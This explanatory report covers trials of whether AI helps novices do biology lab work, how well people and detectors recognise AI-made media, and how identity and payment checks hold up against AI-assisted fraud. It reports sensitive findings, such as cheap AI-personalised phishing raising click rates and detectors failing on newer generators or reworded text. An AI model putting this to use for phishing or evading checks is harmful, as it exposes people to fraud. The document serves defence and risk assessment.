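Active Site's cloning results at first suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle, because most people seemed to know what to do but failed to do it. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the researchers recorded 56 of those 60 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 people completed the task.

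In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. They compared the participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 participants used the wrong selection of materials and four more chose an unsuitable method. That left 29 whose plans could have worked.

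| Group with AI | People | Share who completed cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 77 | 16% |
| People who requested materials | 60 | 20% |
| People with a workable plan | 29 | 41% |

All 12 successes came from those 29 people, so the success rate for the practical work could be as high as 41%. Planning was purely computational, so the models should have been able to help with it, but they often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better.

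If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and the others might have failed even with one. Even with a workable plan, 17 of 29 people failed, so correct advice would have removed only part of the difficulty.

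The reanalysis covers only cloning by people who had AI, so it does not show how often the internet-only group planned badly. Better cloning alone would also not have got anyone through the virus task. The reanalysis still weakens the argument that the trial proved tacit knowledge is a strong barrier, because even a skilled person would fail with a bad plan.

### Smaller and later tests

A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, suggests that AI may help untrained people do laboratory work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who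 had only the internet.

If AI made no difference, groups this small would still show a gap at least that large in favour of AI about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had finished. The paper reports a total of three in the other group, but its description of the attempts adds up to only two.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. In an earlier version, they used a model that could process video and speech, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary by a scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that such an error can waste hours in a laboratory. The o1 model largely avoided the problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

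The UK AI Security Institute has drawn a less reassuring conclusion from its own studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, besides its study of written plans, the institute found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were significantly more helpful for troubleshooting experiments than experts with doctorates. The novices' success is evidence that beginners can do such work, but it does not by itself show that AI improved their performance, since many of Active Site's participants managed the cell task without AI.

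### Other users and newer models

Novices may be the wrong people to study, because AI may help people with some training sooner. Someone with a biology degree who is stuck on one part of a project can ask a precise question and notice a bad answer. Past attackers also had training. For example, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working on biological weapons. A trial that finds little benefit for novices therefore gives little reassurance about people with some skill.

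Novices still matter because there are so many of them. Suppose that willingness to attack is equally rare among 100,000 experts and 100 million novices. If a willing expert has a 10% chance of success and a willing novice has a 0.01% chance, both groups produce the same expected number of successful attacks. Raising the novices' chance by even a small fraction of a percentage point could then greatly increase the total.

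Trials with experts are harder to arrange. In an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the Active Site trial's organisers writes that skilled teams are hard to recruit and success in original research is hard to define. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

A schedule like this makes it hard to keep up with the technology. Four leading models came out while the trial was running, and participants received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By December 2026, the models in the trial were well over a year old. Open-weight models usually lag behind the leading ones, but people can now probably download one at least as capable as those the participants used. The trial is still good evidence about mid-2025, but it doesn't show that today's models give novices little help. The METR essay proposes running trials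 about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between.

Volunteers also differ from attackers in ways that bias the result in both directions. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and did not let them study at home or ask anyone for help. Their sessions totaled 156 hours, about four working weeks, whereas a determined attacker might work for a year. Many participants also made limited use of the models, and 40% never gave a model a photograph, although heavier users did no better at the cell task.

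On the other hand, Active Site gave its volunteers a working laboratory and the materials they needed. It also simplified some tasks and let people attempt them separately, so nobody had to combine the results into one project. An attacker would have to set up a laboratory, get the necessary DNA past any screening and keep the work secret. An attacker's success rate could therefore be higher or lower than the volunteers'.

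### What forecasters expected

The trial's low success rates surprised most specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people who did not yet know the results: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The table compares the median forecasts for completion of the three main tasks with the actual results.

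| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone overestimated the novices, with or without AI. Virologists made the largest errors, possibly because people who have mastered a skill forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

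Parry and colleagues also asked how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median estimate would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Forecasters therefore thought AI's help with laboratory work affected the risk, but they expected a fivefold rise in novices' success to only about double it.

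The median forecast was that, if the study were repeated with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the three tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters assumed slow progress, and they made these forecasts before the reanalysis, which found that part of the problem lay in a kind of advice that models have since become better at giving. Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, but in this case they had overestimated how well those scores would translate into success in a laboratory.

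### Laboratories that need fewer hands

Automation could lower the barrier for untrained people even if they learn no laboratory skills. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the instruments. Its builders used it to improve a method of making DNA, and to store a digital message in DNA and read it back.

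People still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals. Turner points out that they do not show that a novice could use such a system for dangerous work. The person who requests an experiment no longer needs laboratory skill, because the people who run the laboratory supply it.

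A would-be attacker who lacks manual skill could also try to use a company that carries out experiments for remote customers, so the barrier becomes the operator's willingness to refuse a request. AutoDNA checks its instrument instructions in a simulation before running them. This can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place, but a harmful experiment can pass if it is technically correct. Turner recommends that operators screen proposed experiments, control who has access and record who authorised the work. One of AutoDNA's builders agrees that the laboratory would need explicit human approval and a way to pause experiments in progress.

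Few people have access to an automated laboratory like AutoDNA, so for now automation probably weakens the skill barrier less than better advice does. The operators of such a laboratory can also stop a request, whereas nobody supervises a person who practises at home with an open-weight model.

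## Can people or software still recognise AI-made text, images, video and voices?

People do little better than guessing on the most realistic AI-made videos, and many published detectors lose most of their accuracy on content from generators newer than their training data. Text detection has held up better. The best detectors of late 2026 identify about 97% of documents written entirely by AI and almost never flag human writing, although short texts that AI has only reworded are harder to catch. Watermarks and provenance records can identify AI-made content without relying on visible or audible flaws, but only if someone chose to mark it.

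### Three approaches

A person or a program can judge the content itself. People look for signs such as a misshapen hand or an oddly flat voice. A detector program learns statistical traces from examples of real and AI-made content, then scores each new file. Neither approach needs help from the generator's developer, so both can be tried on any content. But a new generator may not leave the traces that the detector learned.

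A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in its output for a matching detector to find. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) describes one method for text. Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model favours tokens on the green list. Readers usually don't notice the pattern, but a detector that can reconstruct the lists can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, 200 tokens of human writing will contain about 100 green ones, and the count will rarely differ from 100 by more than 14. A text with 140 green tokens almost certainly carries the watermark. The method works only if the developer adds the pattern and gives others a way to check for it.

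A provenance record is signed information attached to a file. The main standard, Content Credentials, comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. Each record lists statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI, and a digital signature ties the list to the file, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains. This approach needs the most cooperation because makers of cameras and software have to create the records, websites have to preserve them, and browsers or apps have to display them.

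### What people still notice

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a review of 56 studies in which 86,155 participants judged 55.5% of items correctly across all media, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. Newer results vary widely with the medium, the generator and the way researchers chose their examples.

In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults silent video clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants judged 62.5% of the clips correctly. On average, they predicted their own scores well but overrated themselves compared with other people. Those who were overconfident in their judgements of individual clips were also more willing to share them.

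AI-made videos of someone speaking, which a propagandist might use, seem to be harder to recognise. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge silent five-second clips of speeches and interviews. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips but only 52.6% of the fakes from seven recent generators. They caught 74.5% of the fakes in an older collection of swapped and animated faces. They labelled 25.2% of one new generator's clips as fake, compared with 24.0% of real clips, so they apparently could not distinguish that generator's output from real footage.

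Studies disagree about which kinds of AI-made video are easier to recognise. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) found that people recognised 79% of clips animated from a still image and 43% of clips generated from a written description. Shykula and colleagues found that clips animated from an image were harder to recognise. The generator probably matters more than the method. In a test with videos of wars, disasters and other crises, reviewers recognised 68.6% of clips from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed ones (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*).

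Voice detection is one of the few areas where results can be compared over time. Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 people and 138 voice generators. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Listeners had become more suspicious generally. The 71.2% figure includes many older types of generator, and listeners caught only 61.3% of fakes from commercial ones.

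Scam victims usually wonder whether the caller is a particular relative, and rarely whether the voice is artificial. In one set of experiments described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), people took a cloned voice for the real speaker about 80% of the time. When researchers asked them directly whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged only 37.5% of scam-call recordings correctly. They relied on cues such as emotion, which generators can now imitate. Even listeners with phishing training misjudged most of the clips.

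How well people recognise AI-generated images depends heavily on which images they are shown. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports a large web experiment with portraits from two leading generators of mid-2025, in which people recognised 84.7% of the AI images and 85.7% of the real ones. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used images chosen to be difficult, and 165 people judged 54% correctly. Someone who wants to deceive can also choose the most convincing of many images, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to misuse.

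Training can help a little. After a 30-minute course in 2024, American intelligence analysts' accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 27.7), according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026). They improved mainly by mistaking fewer real images for fakes, not by catching more fakes.

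Recent evidence on how well people recognise AI-made text is scarcer. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large cross-country study in which participants often performed at or below chance on text, images and audio.

### Detectors on newer generators

Researchers can test whether a detector has weakened by running it on older and newer material. The usual score is AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random AI-made item above a random real one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

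*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee et al., 2025) contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people flagged as suspicious during 2024. Open-source detectors' AUROC was 50% lower on this video than in earlier tests, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images. Shykula et al. and Liang et al. instead made their own videos with recent generators.

| Test | Newer material | AUROC on older tests | AUROC on the newer material |
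|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Video, audio and images in circulation in 2024 | Close to 1 | At most 0.58 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Speeches and interviews from seven video generators | 0.76 to 0.94 | 0.44 to 0.70 |
| Liang and colleagues | Crisis videos from nine generators | 0.68 to 0.99 | 0.44 to 0.57 |

After these large drops, several detectors did no better than chance. Newer generators may not explain all of the drop that Chandra and colleagues found. People had submitted much of that material because they couldn't tell whether it was real, and it covered 52 languages, so it was also harder than the earlier tests in other ways. The two video studies matched each fake to a real clip of the same kind of scene, so newer generators are a more likely cause of the drops they found.

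The detectors that Shykula and colleagues tested were all trained on a collection published in 2019. Part of the decline in their performance therefore comes from not updating them, and retraining can reverse some of it. When the researchers retrained the best detector on one recent generator, its average AUROC on scenes kept out of training rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. But retraining on a different generator made almost no difference, and retraining on a third lowered the average to 0.72. A company that updates its detector with new examples may therefore not know whether the update will help with the next generator.

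Commercial detectors do better than open-source ones, partly because companies keep updating them. Chandra and colleagues found that the commercial detectors available in December 2024 still fell short of human forensic analysts, who can trace a clip to its source as well as examine it. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that none of these detectors reached 90% accuracy.

Tests on voices also suggest that detectors need to be kept up to date. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight published detectors on ten voice generators, most of them from 2025. The best had an equal error rate of 29%, meaning that when set to miss 29% of the fakes, it also wrongly flagged 29% of the real recordings. Five did about as well as guessing or worse. Müller and Choong's own detector, trained on a mix of public and internal data, was right 95.5% of the time in 2021 and 94.5%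 in 2026. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on voices from systems built like language models, which are now common. The two tests used different recordings, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a bank that checks callers' voices should not assume that an old detector still works.

Image detectors can fail just as abruptly when the generator changes. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a test on scientific figures, one detector recognised 95.14% of the images from one generator but only 11.58% of those from another, a gap that an average across generators would have hidden. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that existing detectors also lost accuracy on images from the newer generators GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2.

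### The mathematical limit for text

Researchers have worked out how good any text detector could possibly be. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, start from total variation distance (TV), which measures how far human and AI writing differ. TV is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No detector can flag AI texts at a rate that exceeds its false-positive rate by more than TV. Averaging this ceiling over all false-positive rates from 0 to 1 gives

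AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI-written and human text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), and it limits how well any detector can work. If TV is 0.5, the best possible detector has an AUROC of 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If TV is 0.2, the maximum is 0.68, which is too low to be reliable. Catching 90% of AI-written essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others requires a TV of at least 0.89. Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as language models get better at imitating people, and in experiments with the early GPT-2 models, the larger ones came closer to human text.

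Chakraborty and colleagues accept the formula but point out that it applies to a single sample. A moderator who suspects that a program runs a social media account can read hundreds of its posts. For n independent samples, the distance grows roughly as

TVₙ ≈ 1 − e^(−nI),

where I is a number that is greater than zero unless human and AI writing are identical. With enough samples, even a small difference becomes detectable. Suppose that a certain word appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts, and that the posts are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.1, so one post allows an AUROC of at most 0.595. With 100 posts, TV rises to about 0.68 and the limit to about 0.95. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the difference between human and AI writing roughly quadruples it. Longer texts help in a similar way.

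Both results describe an ideal detector, and neither shows how close existing detectors come to that ideal. The reply is also of little help to someone who has received a single short message.

So far, AI writing has remained easy to distinguish from human writing under favourable conditions. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general AI models and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. By the inequality behind the formula, these results imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for these texts. The convergence that Sadasivan and colleagues predicted has not yet made ordinary AI writing hard to detect, probably in part because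 developers train chatbots to be helpful rather than to write like a typical person.

General models have also become much better detectors. On a smaller sample, their accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the comparison with Google's model does not favour the company's product. The detectors had probably already seen some of the public test documents, but that doesn't seem to explain the results, because accuracy was at most 3.4% lower on stories published after the models' training ended.

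### When a new language model arrives

A text detector can work well for years and then fail when a developer releases one new model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by each company's older models and tested them on those rewritten by its next model, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

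For 18 of the 20 new models, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewritten abstracts. They caught only 26.6% of those from GPT-5 and 3.8% of those from Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with over 99% for Muse-Glimmer's predecessor. A detector trained only on GPT-4 output caught at most 0.6% of the abstracts from GPT-5 or any later OpenAI model. But one trained only on output from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of those from Qwen3.8, so a detector's age alone is not enough to tell whether it still works.

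Vocabulary is a better guide to whether a detector trained on one model will work on another. The more the two models' word frequencies differed, the worse the detector did (rank correlation −0.85). A journal could compare a new model's vocabulary with that of older models to decide whether to retest its detector. It would also have to keep testing the detector on text from older models, because detectors trained on OpenAI's newest models caught almost nothing written by GPT-4.

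Nakajima and Mizuno also tested an earlier version of Pangram, which missed 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. Their test differed from the one behind the 97% that Desai and colleagues report, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The abstracts were short and kept a human author's content, whereas Desai and colleagues used documents averaging 751 words, and their 97% refers to texts in which AI supplied both the ideas and the words. When AI had only written or polished a person's ideas, even the leading general models in their test recognised the AI prose just 77% to 81% of the time. Pangram is also designed to ignore light editing. A detector that catches wholly AI-written propaganda may therefore miss propaganda that a person wrote and AI rephrased.

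### Who bears the cost of errors

An institution could run a separate detector for each AI model to try to catch text from all of them. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors this way, each with a false-positive rate of 1%, the combination wrongly flagged 11.9% of human-written abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models had a false-positive rate of only 0.8%, but it missed a third of the abstracts from Muse-Glimmer. The choice between these designs determines whether more of the errors fall on honest authors, whose work is wrongly flagged, or on editors, who receive AI-written abstracts that went undetected.

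A false alarm may seriously harm an honest author. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran Pangram on every submission to its track for position papers and rejected 178 of them, 18.4%, without review. The version of Pangram that Nakajima and Mizuno tested flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts. At that rate, a conference with 970 human-written submissions would probably reject none by mistake. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would reject about ten.

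Schools face the same problem on a larger scale. Turnitin, whose detector many of them use, puts its false-positive rate below 1% of documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). A university that checked 50,000 honest essays a year could still accuse almost 500 students, who may have no good way to prove that they wrote their essays. Earlier studies that Nakajima and Mizuno cite found that detectors wrongly flag non-native English speakers more often. Desai and colleagues report very low error rates, but for English texts in public collections, so their results do not establish how often detectors would wrongly flag these writers.

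*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 230 publications and institutional records about AI in research and peer review. It concludes that safeguards move work, errors and confidentiality risks from one group to another. For example, a detector can save a reviewer from reading a machine-written paper, but someone must then check the flags and handle appeals. There is good evidence that conferences have adopted such safeguards, but much less on how authors change their behaviour afterwards, so it is unclear how much misuse the safeguards prevent.

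The same skill threatens anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, never-published peer reviews, given one review at a time and no list of candidates. Whistleblowers and reviewers who have published enough under their own names may therefore be easier to identify than many propagandists.

People with genuine recordings face a similar problem. Müller and Choong found that listeners in a test now reject more than a third of real speech. If listeners reject real speech that often, a journalist with an authentic recording has a harder time persuading an audience, and a politician caught on tape can more easily call the recording fake.

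### How widely marks and records are in use

Watermarks could get around the limit that Sadasivan and colleagues describe, because they are designed to make AI output different from human work. The researchers accept that the formula then allows near-perfect detection. In practice, *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes the marking of AI content as "limited but growing" and most common for images. OpenAI developed a watermark for text but decided not to deploy it. Google built SynthID, an image watermark that is embedded in the picture itself instead of in attached data. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on it, calls robust watermarking "extremely challenging", partly because the mark must not reduce image quality.

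A watermark identifies only the output of generators that add it. If a detector for one company's watermark finds nothing, the image may be real or may come from another company's generator. Watermarks are therefore better for confirming that something is AI-made than for showing that it is genuine.

Provenance records can also help authenticate genuine material. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that creates them, and Adobe builds them into its editing software. Meta and OpenAI say they intend to attach records to AI-generated images, and Google says it will use them to label images in search results. Amazon and Microsoft also take part in C2PA, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026). Support from large companies does not show what share of files in circulation carry a usable record, because taking part is voluntary and many files lose their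 records in ordinary sharing.

A missing record therefore means little at present. Suppose that 5% of the photos on a website are AI-made and that none of these has a record. If 10% of the real photos have one, a photo without a record has a 5.5% chance of being AI-made, barely above the 5% for all photos on the site. If 99% of the real photos have one, the chance is 84%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that treating a missing record as suspicious would require records on nearly all content, real or artificial. Such a policy would also cast suspicion on people with older cameras or unsupported software.

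A valid record can show that a certain camera took a photo on a certain day, but the scene may still have been staged or the caption may be false.

### Matching known abuse images

Platforms can find much child sexual abuse material without judging what an image shows. They compute a digital fingerprint, called a hash, of each upload and compare it with the hashes of images that investigators or child-protection groups have already confirmed as abusive. This produces few false alarms and stops known images from circulating again.

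A newly generated image is not on any list, so matching cannot find it. This has always been true of new photographs too, but AI lets one person produce new images faster than reviewers can confirm them. If generated images become more common, matching will cover a shrinking share of the material, even though it works as well as ever on the images it was designed for.

Until someone confirms a new image, the platform depends on user reports and on software that classifies the content. This software can miss images or flag innocent family photos, and a false alarm may lead to a police report. Once a reviewer confirms an image, its fingerprint can be added to the list so that later copies are blocked. Victims of intimate deepfakes face the same delay, whatever the legal penalties, because the first copy can spread before anyone reports it.

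## Do identity checks and payment controls still stop AI-assisted fraud?

Payment controls still stop a large share of fraud, but many checks of messages, faces and documents do poorly in tests. In 2025, British banks blocked 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's permission. They were less successful when criminals persuaded customers to make the payment themselves, and losses from those scams rose by 19%. Official figures rarely show how much of either kind of fraud involved AI.

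### A deepfake payment in Hong Kong

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message from someone posing as the firm's chief financial officer in Britain and asking for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but was reassured by a video call with what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues. Hong Kong police later said that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

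That check would have prevented the loss if it had come first. A call to the finance chief on a number from the company's own directory would have exposed the fraud, however convincing the video was. A second approver would have helped only by making a separate call, because the same meeting could have convinced them just as easily.

| Step | Does it depend on telling real from fake? | In the Arup case |
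|---|---|---|
| Message filter | Mostly | The first message reached the employee |
| The target's own suspicion | Mostly | It worked until the video call |
| Voice or face check | Yes | The employee trusted familiar faces and voices |
| Document check on the receiving accounts | Yes | Useful only if criminals had opened the accounts with false papers |
| Payment delay | No | Useful only if someone had used the time to check |
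| Call-back on a known number | No | Contact with head office exposed the fraud, but too late |
| Recovery of funds | No | The alarm came after all 15 transfers |

### Messages and their readers

Email filters check for known bad senders, links and patterns, and a fluent message written for one person may contain none of these. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested such messages on about 7,700 people at a university. The university's commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 emails. For the main experiment, the researchers let all the emails through to see how people would respond.

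About 10% of the people who were sent an AI-personalised email clicked on its link, compared with 3.7% for generic emails written by AI and 4.1% for generic emails written by a person. Emails that the researchers tailored by hand did best, at 24.2%, although only 99 people received one. AI therefore helped mainly by making personalisation cheap. Writing 100 targeted emails by hand took nearly 12 hours, while each AI-written one cost about three cents. The researchers used fairly small open-weight models, so today's best models might do better.

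These people had received training material and a warning to delete suspicious emails at least a week earlier. An attacker may need only one click to cause a loss. If 30 employees receive a generic email and each independently has a 4% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 71%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 96%. A large organisation should therefore expect somebody to click at either rate, and Czybik and colleagues recommend technical measures that limit the damage after a click.

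*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reported much higher click rates among 101 participants. Fully automated AI emails and emails written by human experts each got 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. With only about 25 people in each group, the 54% figures are uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. In both experiments, AI-personalised emails far outperformed generic ones, but the results differ on whether AI has caught up with skilled people.

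Personal details seem to make people less suspicious of an email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.49 between personalisation and suspicion across 35 emails. A mention of the reader's actual work is now much weaker evidence that the sender knows them than it used to be.

Staff training has produced mixed results. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed employees who received simulated phishing emails and immediate feedback for a year. Their susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, but at least 35.5% still fell for one or more tests. New employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the successful phishing interactions. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) found that training lowered failure rates by only about two percentage points among more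 than 19,500 staff of an American hospital system.

How well training works may depend on what it teaches. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of earlier trials, describes a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than further training in rules. People who learn to pause and question a request may cope better with AI-written emails than people who learn to look for spelling mistakes, although the experiment took place before AI chatbots were in wide use.

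### Faces, documents and bots

A scammer also needs an account to receive the money. Someone who opens one online may have to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software then checks the document, compares the selfie with the document's photo, and runs a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. An active check requires the user to perform an action, such as turning their head, while a passive one only analyses the image.

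The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested commercial products for all these checks in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. It set a minimum standard for each measure and did not name the products in its results.

| Check | Products tested | Products that met the minimum standard |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to the document photo | 16 | 10, on every measure |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3, for stopping attacks |
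| Passive liveness | 12 | 1, for stopping attacks |
| Document validation | 7 | 1, for both stopping fakes and accepting genuine documents |

Face matching was the strongest of these checks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that five of the ten successful products also met stricter goals. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that there were 1,632 volunteers. But a good match shows only that two faces are alike, so it is of little use if the document is false or the selfie is not live.

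Document checks were the weakest. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, one product wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. A bank therefore cannot assume that a product is secure just because it rejects many genuine documents.

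Liveness products varied widely. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that the best passive product missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of real users, while one active product missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of real users. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that four products stopped every attack in an earlier DHS round. This does not establish a decline, because the products and attacks may have changed between rounds. The 2025 RIVR results give no separate figure for deepfakes, so they cannot show how much AI has weakened these checks.

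DHS did not test voice checks in these rounds. Published voice detectors perform so unevenly on speech from new generators that a bank would be unwise to identify callers by voice alone.

Websites also use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep programs from opening accounts in bulk. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, asked 1,400 people to solve them. People solved distorted-text puzzles correctly 50% to 84% of the time, while bots in earlier published research did so almost every time. Making such puzzles harder would now mainly keep out people. A CAPTCHA may still slow down a crude program, but solving one is no longer good evidence that a visitor is human.

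Even a perfect identity check would miss some accounts that criminals use, because those accounts belong to real people. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes an account that received $1.3 million from an American home buyer who had followed false payment instructions. The account belonged to a victim of another scam, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

### Stopping the payment

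A bank can check a payment without judging the message that prompted it. Many British banks use confirmation of payee, which compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the British banks' trade body UK Finance, suggests where this helps by dividing scams in which customers authorise the payment into two groups. In one, the customer means to pay a real solicitor, supplier or bank, but a criminal supplies different account details. In the other, the customer pays the intended person, but that person is a fraudster selling a bogus investment or goods that never arrive.

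Losses from redirected payments were about £139 million in 2025, less than a quarter of all authorised losses, down from more than half in 2020. Losses to fraudulent sellers and investment schemes rose by 35% to £437 million. A name check can catch a redirected payment, but not an investment scam in which the victim enters the fraudster's correct account name. Some of the 2025 losses began years earlier, since victims of investment and romance scams may take a long time to realise what has happened. UK Finance credits the fall in redirected payments to prevention and customer education, so the figures do not isolate the effect of name checks.

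UK Finance classifies scams like the one at Arup as CEO fraud, which cost British victims £5.6 million in 2025. That was the lowest total since 2021 and much less than Arup lost in Hong Kong. Deepfake calls can cause very large individual losses, but they had not produced a visible rise in this category by then.

Since October 2024, British law has also let banks delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The delay gives the bank time to investigate, but a customer who still believes the scammer may confirm the payment. When the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved them $226 million.

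Talking to someone outside the scam can therefore work when an automatic warning fails. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. They made 12,034 emergency calls in 2025, and UK Finance says the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses, or about £4,900 per call. This works only for customers who visit a branch or counter.

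A call-back between banks saved an Oregon city government more than $6 million in April 2025. The city had sent the money to the same account that received the home buyer's $1.3 million a month earlier. The FBI had already gotten that account frozen, so the receiving bank asked the city's bank to confirm the instructions. The instructions were false, and the city's bank recalled the payment. The account's history alerted the receiving bank, and it would have been just as useful against a perfect deepfake.

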